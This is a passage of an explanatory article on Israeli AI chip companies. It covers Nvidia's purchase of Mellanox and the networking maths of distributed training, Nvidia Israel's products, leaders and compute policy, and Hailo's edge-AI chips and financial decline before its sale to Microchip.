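# Israel's AI chip companies and their leaders: Nvidia Israel, Hailo and NeuReality

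## AI chips, networks and the purchase of Mellanox, 2019–2020

Nvidia Israel, Hailo and NeuReality are Israeli makers of hardware for artificial intelligence (AI). Nvidia Israel belongs to the American chipmaker Nvidia, which built it on its purchase of the networking company Mellanox. The American chipmaker Microchip Technology has owned Hailo since September 2026, as Peddie reported in *Microchip acquires edge AI leader Hailo* (2026). In October 2026 the American startup Unconventional AI agreed to buy NeuReality and planned to close the deal in the fourth quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Planned Unconventional AI Deal Would Add Israeli Team to Production Effort* (2026).

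An AI model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, together with the arithmetic that turns an input into an output. Training means adjusting the parameters on data, usually on many chips at once. A model that describes street video, for example, is trained on many hours of footage. Inference means running the trained model to answer requests, either on a server in a data centre or on the device that collects the data. The server can take in clips from a whole city and answer questions about them. A much smaller version of the model can run inside a camera and pick out a fallen cyclist without sending any video away. Inference on the device is called edge AI, which is Hailo's business.

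Nearly all of this work consists of huge numbers of simple calculations, most of which do not depend on each other. A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip that does many such calculations in parallel. Nvidia first sold GPUs for computer graphics, and they are now its main product for AI. "AI accelerator" is a wider term for any chip built to speed up the calculations of AI models, including GPUs. A server with an accelerator also needs a host CPU, the general-purpose processor that runs the server and sends data to its accelerators. In the video example, the host CPU receives the clip, unpacks it into frames, sends the frames to the GPU and returns the answer. NeuReality set out to move much of that work onto its own chip. The interconnect is the set of links and switches that carry data between chips and servers, and a network card, or NIC, connects each server to the network.

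### Why training needs a fast network

The camera can do its inference alone, but training a large model on a single chip is not feasible, partly for lack of memory. Training often takes four to ten times as much memory as the model itself, according to *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the network traffic of training. Suppose the data-centre version of the video model has 70 billion parameters at 2 bytes each. The parameters alone would take up 140 GB, so training would need roughly 560 GB to 1.4 TB, while one accelerator holds tens or at best hundreds of gigabytes. Training on one chip would also take too long. By the tutorial's rough estimate, one GPU would need more than three years to train a model of just 1.3 billion parameters on a trillion tokens (fragments of words).

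The simplest way to share the work is to give every chip a full copy of the model and a different portion of the data, though a 70-billion-parameter model would not fit on most chips. Each chip runs its footage through its copy and computes a gradient for each parameter, which measures how the model's error would change if that parameter moved a little. Because the chips process different clips, their gradients differ. If each chip updated its copy using only its own gradients, the copies would become different models. So before every update, the chips add their gradients together and each chip receives the total. Engineers call this operation an all-reduce.

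In the crude method, every chip sends its whole list of gradients to every other chip. With 140 GB of gradients and eight chips, each chip sends 980 GB per update. With a thousand chips, each sends about 140 TB, which is impractical.

A ring all-reduce is much better. *On the Burstiness of Distributed Machine Learning Traffic* (2024) gives an example with four chips. The chips form a circle in which each sends only to the next, and each chip divides its list of gradients into the same four quarters, a, b, c and d.

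1. Chip 1 sends its quarter a to chip 2. At the same moment chip 2 sends its b to chip 3, chip 3 its c to chip 4, and chip 4 its d to chip 1.
2. Each chip adds what it received to its own version of that quarter and passes the sum on. After three such transfers quarter a has been all the way round to chip 4, which now holds the complete total for a. Chip 1 holds the total for b, chip 2 for c and chip 3 for d. This half of the operation is the reduce-scatter.
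3. The finished quarters then go round the circle again, with each chip now copying what it receives instead of adding to it. After three more transfers every chip has all four totals. This half is the all-gather.

With *N* chips there are 2(*N*−1) transfers, and each moves one *N*th of the gradients. For *S* bytes of gradients and links that carry *B* bytes per second, the time is therefore about

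$$T \approx \frac{2(N-1)}{N}\cdot\frac{S}{B}$$

The fraction in front is 1.5 for four chips, 1.75 for eight, and just under 2 for a thousand, so adding chips hardly increases what each one has to send. There is little room to improve on this, because in the all-gather each chip starts with one *N*th of the totals and has to receive the rest. *Efficient Direct-Connect Topologies for Collective Communications* (2022) proves the corresponding lower bound for each half of the operation. As long as the chips themselves do the adding, saving more time requires moving fewer bytes or using faster links.

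For the 70-billion-parameter model, *S* is 140 GB. Across a large number of chips with links of 50 GB per second, the all-reduce takes 2 × 140 / 50, or about 5.6 seconds. Doubling the bandwidth cuts this to 2.8 seconds. Unless the chips have other work to do during the all-reduce, all of this expensive hardware sits idle for that long at every update.

The formula leaves out latency, the small fixed delay in each transfer. A thousand chips in a ring need 1,998 consecutive transfers, and the total delay grows in proportion to the number of chips, which *The Big Send-off* (2025) identifies as the ring's weakness at large scale. Arranging the chips as a tree cuts the count to about 20 rounds, which suits small messages better, but large messages can clog the links near the root. A training network therefore needs low latency as well as high bandwidth.

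Real systems avoid the 5.6-second wait by splitting the model as well as the data. Some chips hold different layers, and others share the arithmetic inside a single layer. If eight chips share one copy of the model, each has only 17.5 GB of gradients to combine with those of its counterparts in other copies, which takes about 0.7 seconds at 50 GB per second. Systems also send the gradients that are ready while the chips are still computing the rest.

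But splitting the model also creates traffic. In an example from Avesani and colleagues, eight GPUs share the layers of a small language model and must combine about 50 MB of intermediate results every 1.5 milliseconds. By the ring formula, each GPU would need a link of nearly 60 GB per second to keep up. Engineers usually keep this kind of exchange inside one server, where Nvidia's NVLink connections join the GPUs directly, and leave less frequent exchanges to the network between servers, which was Mellanox's business.

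### What Mellanox made

Eyal Waldman, Michael Kagan and seven others founded Mellanox in May 1999 in Yokneam Illit, in northern Israel. Waldman, a former infantry officer who had studied at the Technion, Israel's institute of technology, was still chief executive when Nvidia bought the company twenty years later. Mellanox sold network cards, switches, cables and the software to run them. Its products supported Ethernet, the standard that most of the world's networks use, and InfiniBand, a standard with very low latency for supercomputers and other large clusters.

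Much of the appeal of these products lay in remote direct memory access, or RDMA. Ordinary network traffic goes through the operating system at both ends. The sending server's CPU copies the data within memory and prepares it for sending, and the receiving server's CPU does the same in reverse. At hundreds of gigabits per second, this work can become the bottleneck. With RDMA, the network card in one server reads the data directly from that server's memory, and the card in the other writes it directly into its server's memory, with little work for either CPU. GPUDirect RDMA also lets the card read and write the GPU's memory, so gradients need not pass through the host's memory. InfiniBand supports RDMA natively, and Ethernet can carry it through an added protocol called RoCE (RDMA over Converged Ethernet).

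When Nvidia asked for permission to buy Mellanox, it argued that customers could swap InfiniBand for Ethernet, which it said was similar on every relevant measure. The European Commission's *Case M.9424* (2019), the EU's merger decision, rejects this. Commission officials had questioned customers, server makers and competitors. Every competitor and server maker that expressed a view named some work for which it would consider only InfiniBand or a similar specialised network, typically training AI models on hundreds or thousands of servers. Competitors thought building a rival to InfiniBand would take at least three years.

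Mellanox supplied between 60 and 70 percent of these specialised networks in 2018, measured by the number of newly installed supercomputers (the companies had no sales figures for this market). It had a similar share, by value, of Ethernet cards running at 25 gigabits per second or more. Its share of Ethernet switches was under 5 percent, though SiliconANGLE reported that demand for them had risen 70 percent in a year.

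Mellanox's fastest InfiniBand products ran at 200 gigabits per second, and the competing specialised networks ran at 100. With one link per chip, the formula gives 11 seconds for the 140 GB of gradients at the higher speed and 22 seconds at the lower. An Ethernet card at 10 gigabits per second would take almost four minutes.

### The sale

Mellanox came up for sale because of pressure from a shareholder, the investment firm Starboard. Starboard bought more than 10 percent of the company in November 2017, pressed it to improve its margins and consider a sale, and threatened to replace the whole board, according to CRN's *8 Things To Know About The $6.9B Nvidia-Mellanox Acquisition*. Mellanox received a first approach in August 2018, at $102 a share.

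The bidding is unusually well documented because Mellanox had to describe it in a filing to shareholders before they voted. Globes' *Seven cos in bidding war pushed up Mellanox's price* uses that filing to recount the bidding round by round, identifying the rivals by letter. Hazani (2019), in *The Gap Between Nvidia and Intel's Mellanox Bid?*, names the other two finalists as Intel and Xilinx, a maker of reprogrammable chips, and gives enough detail to match their names to the letters.

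| Bids per share | Nvidia | Intel | Xilinx |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | $105 | $107 | $104.50 |
| January 2019 | $107 | $110 | $106.60 |
| Late February 2019 | $115 | $115 | $109.75 |
| Final, March 2019 | $125 | $122.50 | $121 |

Nvidia bid less than Intel, the other front-runner, for most of the contest. In early March it was still offering $115 a share when Waldman told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to go above $120. Huang offered $125, valid for that day only, and got exclusive talks. His offer was worth $148 million more in total than Intel's last bid. Press reports at the time of the deal put Intel's offer at about $6 billion, which made the contest look less close than it was.

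Nvidia and Mellanox signed the deal on 10 March 2019 and announced it the next day. Nvidia would pay $125 a share in cash, or about $6.9 billion in total, according to the press release reproduced in EMSNow's *NVIDIA to Acquire Mellanox for $6.9 Billion*. Dobush (2019), in *Nvidia Outbids Intel to Acquire Israeli Chipmaker Mellanox for $6.9 Billion*, put the premium at 14 percent over the last closing price. That figure understates the premium, because rumours of a sale had been pushing the shares up since October. Nvidia's offer was about 60 percent above the share price before the first approach, which was about $77. The total price was also about five times the revenue that Mellanox expected for 2019.

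Huang said in the announcement by NVIDIA (2019) that the company was buying Mellanox because AI and data science would need data centres in which a network joins huge numbers of computers into "a giant datacenter-scale compute engine". In a statement quoted in TweakTown's *NVIDIA acquires Mellanox in a deal worth $6.9 billion*, Waldman called the sale "a natural extension of our longstanding partnership" and mentioned the two companies' similar cultures. Nvidia's DGX-1, a server with eight GPUs, already came with four InfiniBand cards from Mellanox.

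*Letter From Jensen* (Huang, 2020), written to staff when the deal closed, gives the fullest account of Nvidia's thinking. Its main argument rests on Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a job helps only as far as the remaining parts allow. Say a job spends 90 seconds on calculation and 10 on moving data. GPUs that calculate ten times faster bring the total down to 19 seconds, more than half of it spent moving data. At fifty times faster, the total is about 12 seconds, 10 of them spent moving data. Huang said Nvidia's chips sped up calculation by 10 to 50 times, so a company selling only GPUs would soon leave its customers waiting for the network. He also expected data centres to separate their CPU servers, GPU servers and storage into pools that grow independently, which makes the network between the pools matter more. The letter celebrates a $7 billion purchase, so it is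 hardly neutral evidence, but the all-reduce arithmetic supports the same conclusion.

AMD and Intel complained to the European Commission that Nvidia might make Mellanox's products work best with its own GPUs, or sell the two only together. AMD was then Nvidia's only rival in data-centre GPUs, and Intel was about to enter that market. The Commission examined the complaint and cleared the purchase on 19 December 2019. China was the last to approve it, in April 2020, and attached conditions.

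NVIDIA (2020) reported to the US securities regulator that it had completed the purchase of Mellanox on 27 April 2020 for about $7.0 billion. Huang wrote in his letter that there were 2,500 employees in Israel on that day. Calcalist's *Why Nvidia calls Israel its "second home"* gives a figure of 2,000 at the time of the purchase and around 5,000 since.

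## Nvidia's Israeli arm since 2020: products, leaders and compute policy

Nvidia kept Mellanox's main product lines after the purchase, and engineers in Israel still develop them: ConnectX network cards, BlueField data processing units, Quantum switches for InfiniBand and Spectrum switches for Ethernet. Those engineers are also responsible for the NVLink switch chips, which now connect the GPUs of a whole rack, not only those in one server. A team in Santa Clara, California, first developed these chips, according to Globes' *Nvidia Israel to benefit from huge Saudi deal*. Nvidia moved the work to Israel after buying Mellanox because the engineers there knew how to design links between processors.

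Israel's share of the work is easiest to see in Rubin, the AI platform that Nvidia announced in January 2026. CTech's *Nvidia leans on Israeli R&D in new Rubin AI platform* lists four of its six chips as developed in Israel: the ConnectX-9 card, the BlueField-4 unit, the Spectrum-6 Ethernet switch and the NVLink 6 switch. But CTech also writes in that article that Israeli teams developed some of the parts and only had a large role in others. Globes' *Nvidia CEO presents almost all-Israeli supercomputer* reported that part of the work on a fifth chip, the Vera host CPU, also took place in Israel, where Intel had long designed processors. Neither outlet credits Israel with the sixth, the Rubin GPU, which does most of the arithmetic.

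### From a GPU in one rack to a GPU in another

The largest Rubin system is a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs. Each GPU has 3.6 TB per second of NVLink bandwidth, counting both directions (Nvidia, 2026), so it can send at about 1.8 TB per second. When a GPU sends a 10 MB piece of its gradients to another GPU in the same rack, the piece goes through an NVLink switch and arrives in about 6 microseconds, plus a small delay.

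If the other GPU is in a different rack, the piece takes a longer route:

1. A ConnectX card reads the piece from the GPU's memory by RDMA, cuts it into packets and puts the destination's address on each.
2. The packets go to a switch near the rack. This is a Quantum switch if the customer chose InfiniBand and a Spectrum switch if it chose Ethernet.
3. That switch passes them to a second layer of switches, which connects the racks and offers many possible routes. Ordinary Ethernet usually keeps all the packets of one transfer on one route, so two large transfers can collide on a link while the next link is idle. Nvidia's Spectrum-X system spreads the packets over whichever routes are least busy.
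4. Packets that took different routes can arrive in the wrong order. The ConnectX card at the far end writes each one into its proper place in the receiving GPU's memory, and that GPU adds the piece to its own gradients.

Spectrum-X combines a switch with network cards because steps 3 and 4 depend on each other. Globes' *Nvidia presents next generation AI chips developed in Israel* gives a top speed of 800 gigabits per second for the earlier ConnectX-8 card. At that speed, the 10 MB take 100 microseconds to leave the server, about 18 times as long as the trip inside the rack.

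An NVLink 6 switch can also add the gradient lists itself, so each GPU sends its list only once. This takes roughly half as long as a ring all-reduce. Quantum switches do the same for traffic between racks, using a technique Mellanox introduced before its sale to Nvidia.

BlueField is a data processing unit (DPU), a chip that takes networking, storage and security work off a server's host CPU. In a shared data centre, it can keep one customer's traffic separate from another's. BlueField-4 is also used in inference. A language model stores intermediate results for the text it has already processed so it does not have to recompute them for every new word. In long conversations, these results can outgrow the GPU's memory, and BlueField-4 manages a storage system that holds them and lets several servers share them.

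Nvidia says Rubin can train "mixture of experts" models with a quarter of the GPUs that its predecessor, Blackwell, needs. These models contain many sub-networks, called experts, but use only a few of them to process each word. The experts sit on different GPUs, so data constantly moves between the GPUs, and a faster NVLink should help a great deal. But the announcement doesn't separate the network's effect from the new GPU's, and the comparison is Nvidia's own. Nvidia had shipped the first racks by November 2026, so customers can now test the claim.

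### What networking earns

Nvidia sold about $21 billion of networking products in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. This figure is calculated, because the company has stopped publishing it. Nvidia reported total revenue of $115.8 billion, and its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors that networking was still 18 percent of the total.

Globes' *Nvidia Israel Q3 revenue jumped to $21b* (2026) reports that revenue rose 156 percent in a year and 25 percent in a quarter. The annual figure fits the $8.2 billion that Calcalist gave for the same quarter of 2025, but the quarterly figure looks like a mistake. Globes' *Nvidia strengthens position as Israel's co with biggest revenue* (2026) had put the previous quarter's revenue at $17.5 billion, which makes the rise 20 percent, the same as for Nvidia as a whole.

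This figure measures revenue from a product line, though Globes calls it Nvidia Israel's revenue. Other companies manufacture the cards and switches for Nvidia, which sells them worldwide. The figure also excludes Israeli work on the Vera CPU. NEWSru.co.il's *Выручка Nvidia от сетевых решений, разработанных в Израиле, выросла за год* (2026) refers more carefully to networking products developed mainly by the Israeli unit.

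Israel's national accounts count part of the value of chips made abroad as Israeli output, because the terms of the Mellanox deal keep Mellanox's intellectual property attributed to Israel. i24NEWS's *Israeli treasury examines economic risks tied to Nvidia* (2026) reports this from the newspaper TheMarker, along with an estimate that Nvidia brings in about NIS 10 billion a year in Israeli taxes. The Bank of Israel forecast economic growth of 5.6 percent for 2026, and 3.4 percent without Nvidia's contribution. The Finance Ministry has begun to study how a downturn at the company would affect the economy.

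### Who runs it

Eyal Waldman left in November 2020, about half a year after the sale closed. Amit Krig now heads the Israeli site and is also Nvidia's senior vice-president for networking software. Tamir Azarzar, another senior vice-president, oversees the design of the networking chips. Michael Kagan is chief technology officer of all of Nvidia. He still held that post in November 2026, when The Times of Israel's *Jensen Huang's dramatic exit clouds Nvidia's plans to expand its Israel footprint* named him as a possible successor to Huang. Huang had just resigned, but he returned within two weeks. Gal Chechik leads an AI research group at the Israeli centre.

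At a business conference in December 2026, Krig called the network the "sophisticated nervous system" that thousands of GPUs need. Globes' *Nvidia Israel head* (2026) also reports that Krig attributes the Israeli arm's success to its engineers developing whole products and being responsible for them, whereas many foreign companies' research centres in Israel supply only parts of something managed elsewhere. For the same reason, Krig wants Israel to produce more independent companies like Mellanox. Mellanox is a slightly awkward example, because it stopped being independent when it joined Nvidia, and most of the growth came afterwards.

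In Globes' *Mellanox makes Nvidia world's biggest communications co* (2026), Dion Harris, who works with Nvidia's largest data-centre customers, expects AI agents to need several kinds of processor working together, often at different sites. These agents are programs that carry out long tasks with many steps. The network then has to connect everything from the chips in one rack to data centres far apart. Nvidia already sells a version of Spectrum-X for sites hundreds of kilometres apart. At a Tel Aviv conference in November 2026, Kagan spoke more about Israel than about the technology, and ranked the country behind only the United States and China as a technology hub.

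### Staff and acquisitions

Nvidia has about 6,000 employees in Israel. Krig gave that number in December 2026 and said it had been under 3,000 roughly five years earlier. That July, Globes' *Nvidia inaugurates expanded Beersheva R&D center* reported more than 6,000, three times as many as at the purchase. A tripling fits Calcalist's starting figure better than Huang's, but the staff has more than doubled from either figure. The 5,000 that newspapers often repeat was correct for 2025.

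Most of this growth came from hiring. Nvidia hired about 1,000 people a year in Israel in the two years to mid-2025, and the startups it bought added little to the total, according to CTech's *Why Nvidia's new mega Israeli hub may eclipse Intel's legacy*.

The first was Excelero, a storage software company, for $35 million in 2022. In 2024 Nvidia paid about $700 million for Run:ai, whose software divides a pool of GPUs among many users and jobs, and about $300 million for Deci, which makes trained models smaller and faster to run. In February 2026 it paid $60 million for Illumex, which translates a company's internal data into terms an AI model can use.

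Nvidia has discussed a larger purchase, that of AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer of language models. AI21's chairman, Amnon Shashua, confirmed in January 2026 that the company was talking to Nvidia and others, but he did not think a deal was close. None of CTech's headlines about Nvidia up to late May reports a deal.

### What stands and what is still on paper

Most of Nvidia's Israeli staff work in Yokneam, where Mellanox was based. Nvidia's Israel-1 supercomputer has been running there since late 2023, and in February 2026 the company signed a ten-year lease, worth $73 million, on another 29,000 square metres in the town. Nvidia also has offices in Tel Aviv, Ra'anana, Tel Hai and Beersheba. In July 2026 the Beersheba centre moved to a new building, where it has 3,000 square metres, three times its former space. The centre had more than 150 employees when the new building opened, and Nvidia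 plans to hire hundreds more there.

Reports differ on a much larger data centre near Yokneam. In the autumn of 2025 CTech's *Nvidia's Israeli expansion accelerates with hundreds of new hires* described a $500 million site of 10,000 square metres as already under construction. Two months later Ynetnews' *Nvidia doubles down on its 'second home' Israel* reported that Nvidia would soon build one of 30,000 square metres in the Mevo Carmel industrial zone. These may be the same project. Ynetnews' *Nvidia unveils its new technological vision with new R&D center in Israel* gives a power supply of up to 30 megawatts. Nvidia intends to reserve the computers for its own research, so the site would not add to the computing power Israeli companies can rent.

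Nvidia announced its planned campus at Kiryat Tivon, a town near Yokneam, in December 2025. It would have 160,000 square metres of buildings and room for more than 10,000 people. Construction should begin in 2027, and the first employees should move in during 2031. Krig, who lives in the town, handled the negotiations with the state, according to The Jewish Chronicle (2025).

Officials say the state is selling the land at a 51 percent discount. The Jewish Chronicle gives a price of about $28 million and a discount of about $21.7 million, which works out at 44 percent. Either discount is small for Nvidia, which at its latest revenue takes in $21.7 million in about 25 minutes. Calcalist made a similar comparison when the deal was new and argued that the government should have used Nvidia's presence to build computing capacity for universities and hospitals.

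Huang's resignation briefly put the campus in doubt because he had been its main advocate. Tal Aspir of the consulting firm BDO told The Times of Israel that any successor would have little reason to disturb the engineers behind Nvidia's networks, but that the campus timetable was worth watching. After Huang's return, Krig said the Israeli arm was telling its partners it was "business as usual".

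### American export rules

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. The United States and 18 close allies faced few restrictions, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost nothing. Israel was in the large group in between, where each country had a quota of computing power equal to about 50,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs for 2025 to 2027. Small orders did not count towards the quota, and companies that met security requirements could apply to buy more.

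Supporters of the rule wanted to keep the largest training clusters in the United States and allied countries. They also wanted to stop Chinese companies from smuggling the chips through third countries or renting them in foreign data centres. A ban on sales to China alone leaves both routes open.

Nvidia objected from its American headquarters. Ned Finkle, its vice-president for government affairs, called the rule a "sweeping overreach" and said that it would weaken American companies without making the country safer, partly because it covered technology already common in gaming computers. Nvidia stood to lose sales, but it also objected on the strategic ground that countries unable to buy enough American chips would look for another supplier, eventually a Chinese one.

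On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. The withdrawal left Israel under the rules of October 2023, which let companies ship advanced AI chips there without a licence unless the buyer had its headquarters in China or another restricted country.

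### China's case over Mellanox

China's competition authority attached conditions to Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox that are still causing Nvidia trouble. They required Nvidia to keep supplying its GPUs and Mellanox's network equipment to Chinese customers on fair terms, and to keep both working with competitors' products. Nvidia also could not force customers to buy the two together.

From 2022, American export controls stopped Nvidia from selling its best GPUs in China, which made the promise to keep supplying them hard to honour. The authority opened an investigation in December 2024, a week after Washington tightened its chip controls again. In September 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken China's antimonopoly law and the conditions of the approval, without saying which conditions or how. Nvidia said it complied with the law. That November the White House said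 China had agreed to end its investigations of American chip companies, but by then the authority had published only the preliminary finding.

Krig and Kagan have said little in public about either dispute, even though the Chinese one concerns the company that Kagan helped to found.

### Computing power inside Israel

In January 2026, Israel's government opened applications to use a national supercomputer, which the cloud company Nebius built and runs after winning a state tender. Israel Innovation Authority's *Access to National Supercomputer is Open, Offering Discounted Nvidia B200 GPUs Accelerators* (2026) describes a programme that will allocate 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 GPUs over the coming years at below market price, 70 percent of them to companies training models and 30 percent to academic researchers. Companies must request at least 16 GPUs and research groups at least 8, for one to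 six months.

If every recipient got the minimum allocation, the 1,000 GPUs could serve 43 companies and 37 research groups at once. Sixteen B200s have nearly 3 TB of memory, enough to hold a 70-billion-parameter model during training. But training such a model from scratch on a trillion tokens would probably take sixteen B200s more than six months, so the smallest grants suit training smaller models or adapting existing ones.

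Private plans are far larger. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that four companies, Crusoe, Highrise AI, Nebius and SDS AI, would install more than 200,000 of its GPUs in Israel in stages through 2030. A B200 has more than twice the computing power of an H100, so the planned total is at least eight times the quota that the diffusion rule would have given Israel, though over a longer period. Under that rule the companies would have needed special permission for most of the GPUs.

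Krig has been much more willing to talk about this than about export controls. Some Israeli officials doubt that large data centres make economic sense for the country. Krig told the December conference that Israel needs them anyway, because some companies that matter to Nvidia cannot send their data abroad, and predicted "hundreds and thousands of jobs" from building and running them. Krig also called for an open debate about the electricity and water that data centres use, and mentioned solar power and closed cooling systems that lose almost no liquid. Nvidia will supply the GPUs and networks for all these sites, so Krig is not a neutral judge of whether Israel needs them. Krig's stronger argument is that some data cannot leave the country, but this does not show that Israel needs 200,000 GPUs to handle it.

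## Hailo under Orr Danon, 2017–2026

Hailo makes chips that process data outside data centres. Orr Danon, Avi Baum, Hadar Zeitlin and Rami Feig founded the company in Tel Aviv in February 2017. All four had served in an elite technology unit of the Israeli military. Danon became chief executive after Feig's death, and Baum became chief technology officer. Zeitlin, the chief business officer, had left by July 2026, according to *נחשף בגלובס* (וייזברג, 2026). The first investor, Zohar Zisapel, chaired the board until his death, and Rakefet Russak-Aminoach took over in May 2024. Eyal Waldman, the co-founder of Mellanox, sat on Hailo's advisory board.

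Danon said in a statement reproduced in Techtime's *Microchip to Acquire Hailo* that he wanted to make AI affordable "outside the realm of data-centers". CTech's *Microchip acquires Hailo after Israeli AI chip startup's dramatic fall* gives the usual reasons for edge AI: less delay, less network traffic and lower power use. If a city's 1,000 street cameras each send video at 4 megabits per second, the network has to carry 4 gigabits per second all day, and most of the footage shows nothing of interest. With edge AI, each camera sends only short alerts, and the footage stays private unless someone asks for it. Delay matters more for a drone or a car, since neither can wait for a distant server or stop working when the connection drops. But every device needs its own chip, which is often underused, while a GPU in a data centre can serve many users in turn.

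### How the chip runs a neural network

Hailo's chips run neural networks, models that calculate in layers, each passing its results to the next. An ordinary processor uses the same computing units for each layer in turn. It fetches a layer's parameters from a separate memory chip, does the arithmetic, and often writes the results back to memory for the next layer. Fetching a number from another chip takes far more energy than multiplying it. Peddie considers this movement of data the real bottleneck in most edge inference.

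Hailo put small blocks of memory among the computing units and gave each layer its own share of both. SiliconANGLE's *Edge AI chip startup Hailo to go public via SPAC merger* (2026) gives the company's name for this: a "structure-driven dataflow architecture". A camera that looks for fallen cyclists would use it as follows:

1. A developer trains the network, usually on GPUs, and gives it to Hailo's compiler, a program that translates it into a form the chip can run.
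2. The compiler works out how much arithmetic and memory each layer needs.
3. It assigns computing units and memory to each layer accordingly, and places consecutive layers next to each other on the chip.
4. The chip loads each layer's parameters into the memory beside that layer's computing units.
5. When an image arrives, the first layer processes it and passes the results a very short distance to the second. While the second layer works on them, the first can start on the next image.

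How the compiler divides the chip among layers matters because the slowest layer limits how many images the chip can process per second. For example, three layers might need 6, 3 and 1 billion operations per image on a chip that does a trillion per second. If each layer gets a third of the chip, the first takes 18 milliseconds per image while the others finish in 9 and 3 milliseconds and wait, so the chip processes about 55 images per second. If they get 60, 30 and 10 percent, each takes 10 milliseconds, and the chip processes 100 images per second.

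This works best when the whole network fits on the chip. The compiler has to split a larger network into parts that the chip loads one after another, which brings back some of the data movement the design is meant to avoid.

### The chips and their uses

Hailo unveiled its first chip, Hailo-8, in May 2019. It performs up to 26 trillion operations per second (TOPS) and works alongside a device's main processor. iMotion, a Chinese maker of automated driving systems, chose it for a controller that handles ten cameras and five radars, partly because the chip uses so little power that the controller needs no fan. Hailo-8L, a cheaper version, reaches 13 TOPS and typically uses 1.5 watts. Raspberry Pi, which makes small low-cost computers, chose it for an add-on kit.

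Hailo-15 is a complete camera processor. Besides running neural networks, it cleans up the raw picture from the sensor and compresses the video, so a camera maker doesn't need separate chips for those jobs.

Hailo-10H, announced in July 2025, is for generative models, such as language models. It reaches 40 TOPS on 4-bit numbers at about 2.5 watts. A chip can usually do only about half as many 8-bit calculations, and vision networks normally use 8 bits, so Hailo-10H isn't necessarily faster than Hailo-8 at recognising objects. ASUS combined Hailo-10H with 8 GB of memory in a USB device.

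### What 26 TOPS means for a camera

ResNet-50, a standard network for recognising objects, needs about 8 billion operations per image. Dividing Hailo-8's peak speed by that number gives a ceiling:

$$\frac{26\times10^{12}}{8\times10^{9}} \approx 3{,}250 \text{ images per second}$$

That would be enough for a hundred cameras at ResNet-50's normal image size of 224 by 224 pixels. A high-definition video frame has about 41 times as many pixels, and the computation required grows roughly in proportion. The maximum for high-definition video is therefore about 79 frames per second, enough for two cameras at 30 frames per second each.

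Real programs run below a chip's peak speed. Some layers leave part of their computing units unused, the compiler can't always match the shares exactly to the work, and a chip may have to wait while it loads the next part of a large network. At half their peak speeds, Hailo-8 could handle one of those cameras but not two, and Hailo-8L would process about 20 frames per second and fall behind. Developers therefore often shrink each frame before the network processes it, which works well enough for finding a cyclist in the road but less well for reading a distant number plate.

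### Why language models are harder

More TOPS would do little for a language model on a device like this. A vision network applies the same parameters at many positions in an image. ResNet-50 has about 25 million parameters and does about 4 billion multiplications per image, so it uses each parameter about 160 times on average. A language model writing an answer uses each parameter only once per token. The chip has to read the whole model from memory for every token it writes, so

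$$\text{tokens per second} \le \frac{\text{memory bandwidth}}{\text{model size in bytes}}$$

A language model with 1.5 billion parameters takes up 0.75 GB at 4 bits each, far too much for the small memories inside the chip, so the parameters have to be stored in separate memory, which Hailo's original design tried to avoid. The ASUS device uses LPDDR4 memory. If its connection to the chip is 32 bits wide, as is common in small devices, it can carry at most about 17 GB per second, which allows about 23 tokens per second. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, so 40 TOPS would be enough for more than 13,000 tokens per second, and the computing units would be idle more than 99 percent of the time. A model with 7 billion parameters could produce at most five tokens per second.

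The computing units are more useful while the model reads the user's question, because the model can process all the words together and use each parameter many times. Data centres also reuse parameters by answering many users at once. A device with one user can't do this, so when Hailo moved into generative AI, its design had less of an advantage than in vision.

### Funding and decline

Hailo raised $84.5 million between 2017 and 2020. In June 2021 it planned to list on Nasdaq within about a year at a valuation of $1.5 billion to $2 billion, according to CTech's *Hailo*, an index of the outlet's stories about the company, but it did not list. It raised $136 million in October 2021 at a valuation of about $1 billion. In April 2024 it raised another $120 million at a valuation of $1.2 billion and introduced the Hailo-10. These rounds total about $340 million, though some reports put the figure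 as high as $350 million or slightly more.

In January 2026 Hailo laid off just under 30 people. The company told CTech that it was moving into robotics and away from fields that were adopting AI more slowly (*AI chip unicorn Hailo to lay off nearly 10% of staff*). It also said it "is expected to raise significant capital". According to Globes' *Hailo cuts 10% of workforce*, the company said the change had nothing to do with financing.

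That assurance is hard to believe, because Hailo borrowed $9 million the same month at 1.5 percent interest per month, or nearly 20 percent a year with compounding. The rate could double if Hailo did not find a buyer or list its shares within a year. The lender was Delek Automotive, an Israeli car importer and one of Hailo's largest shareholders. Globes' *Hailo lays off 50% of workforce* reports emergency borrowing of $12 million from several interested parties, so Delek's loan may have been part of a larger one.

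Delek trades on the Tel Aviv Stock Exchange, and its accounts are the best record of what investors lost. Sternlicht (2021), in *The entrepreneur with an eye for autotech unicorns*, reported that Delek put $18 million into Hailo's 2021 round, which brought its stake to 12 percent. CTech's *Cash-strapped AI chip startup Hailo sees valuation halved to under $500 million* reports that the stake's value in Delek's books fell from about NIS 412 million at the end of 2024 to about NIS 170 million ($55 million) a year later, a loss of roughly $77 million. Since Delek owned 12.1 percent, the remaining value implies that the whole company was worth about $455 million.

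The same accounts revealed that Hailo planned to merge with a SPAC, a listed shell company that has already raised money to take another business public. The merger would have brought in cash quickly. By June it had stalled, and Hailo had no other merger lined up.

On 8 June Hailo announced that it was laying off about 110 people, half its staff. In Techtime's *Hailo Lays Off Half Its Workforce as It Seeks a Buyer* (2026), Danon said the cuts would let Hailo keep its lead in technology, and that AI was moving "beyond the cloud and into the physical world". The company also said it wanted to be easier for a buyer or investor to take on. Delek said the same day that it would write off most of its investment. Delek recorded another $54 million loss in August, bringing the total to about $131 million since the end of 2024. These losses measure the fall in Delek's estimate of its stake's value,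 not the cash it had invested.

By mid-July an American chipmaker was negotiating to buy Hailo for tens of millions of dollars, according to Globes' *US chipmaker in advanced talks to buy Hailo* (2026). Microchip (2026) announced on 24 July that it had agreed to buy the company. It gave no price and said the purchase would not materially affect its results. It completed the deal on 21 September.

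### Why Hailo could not stay independent

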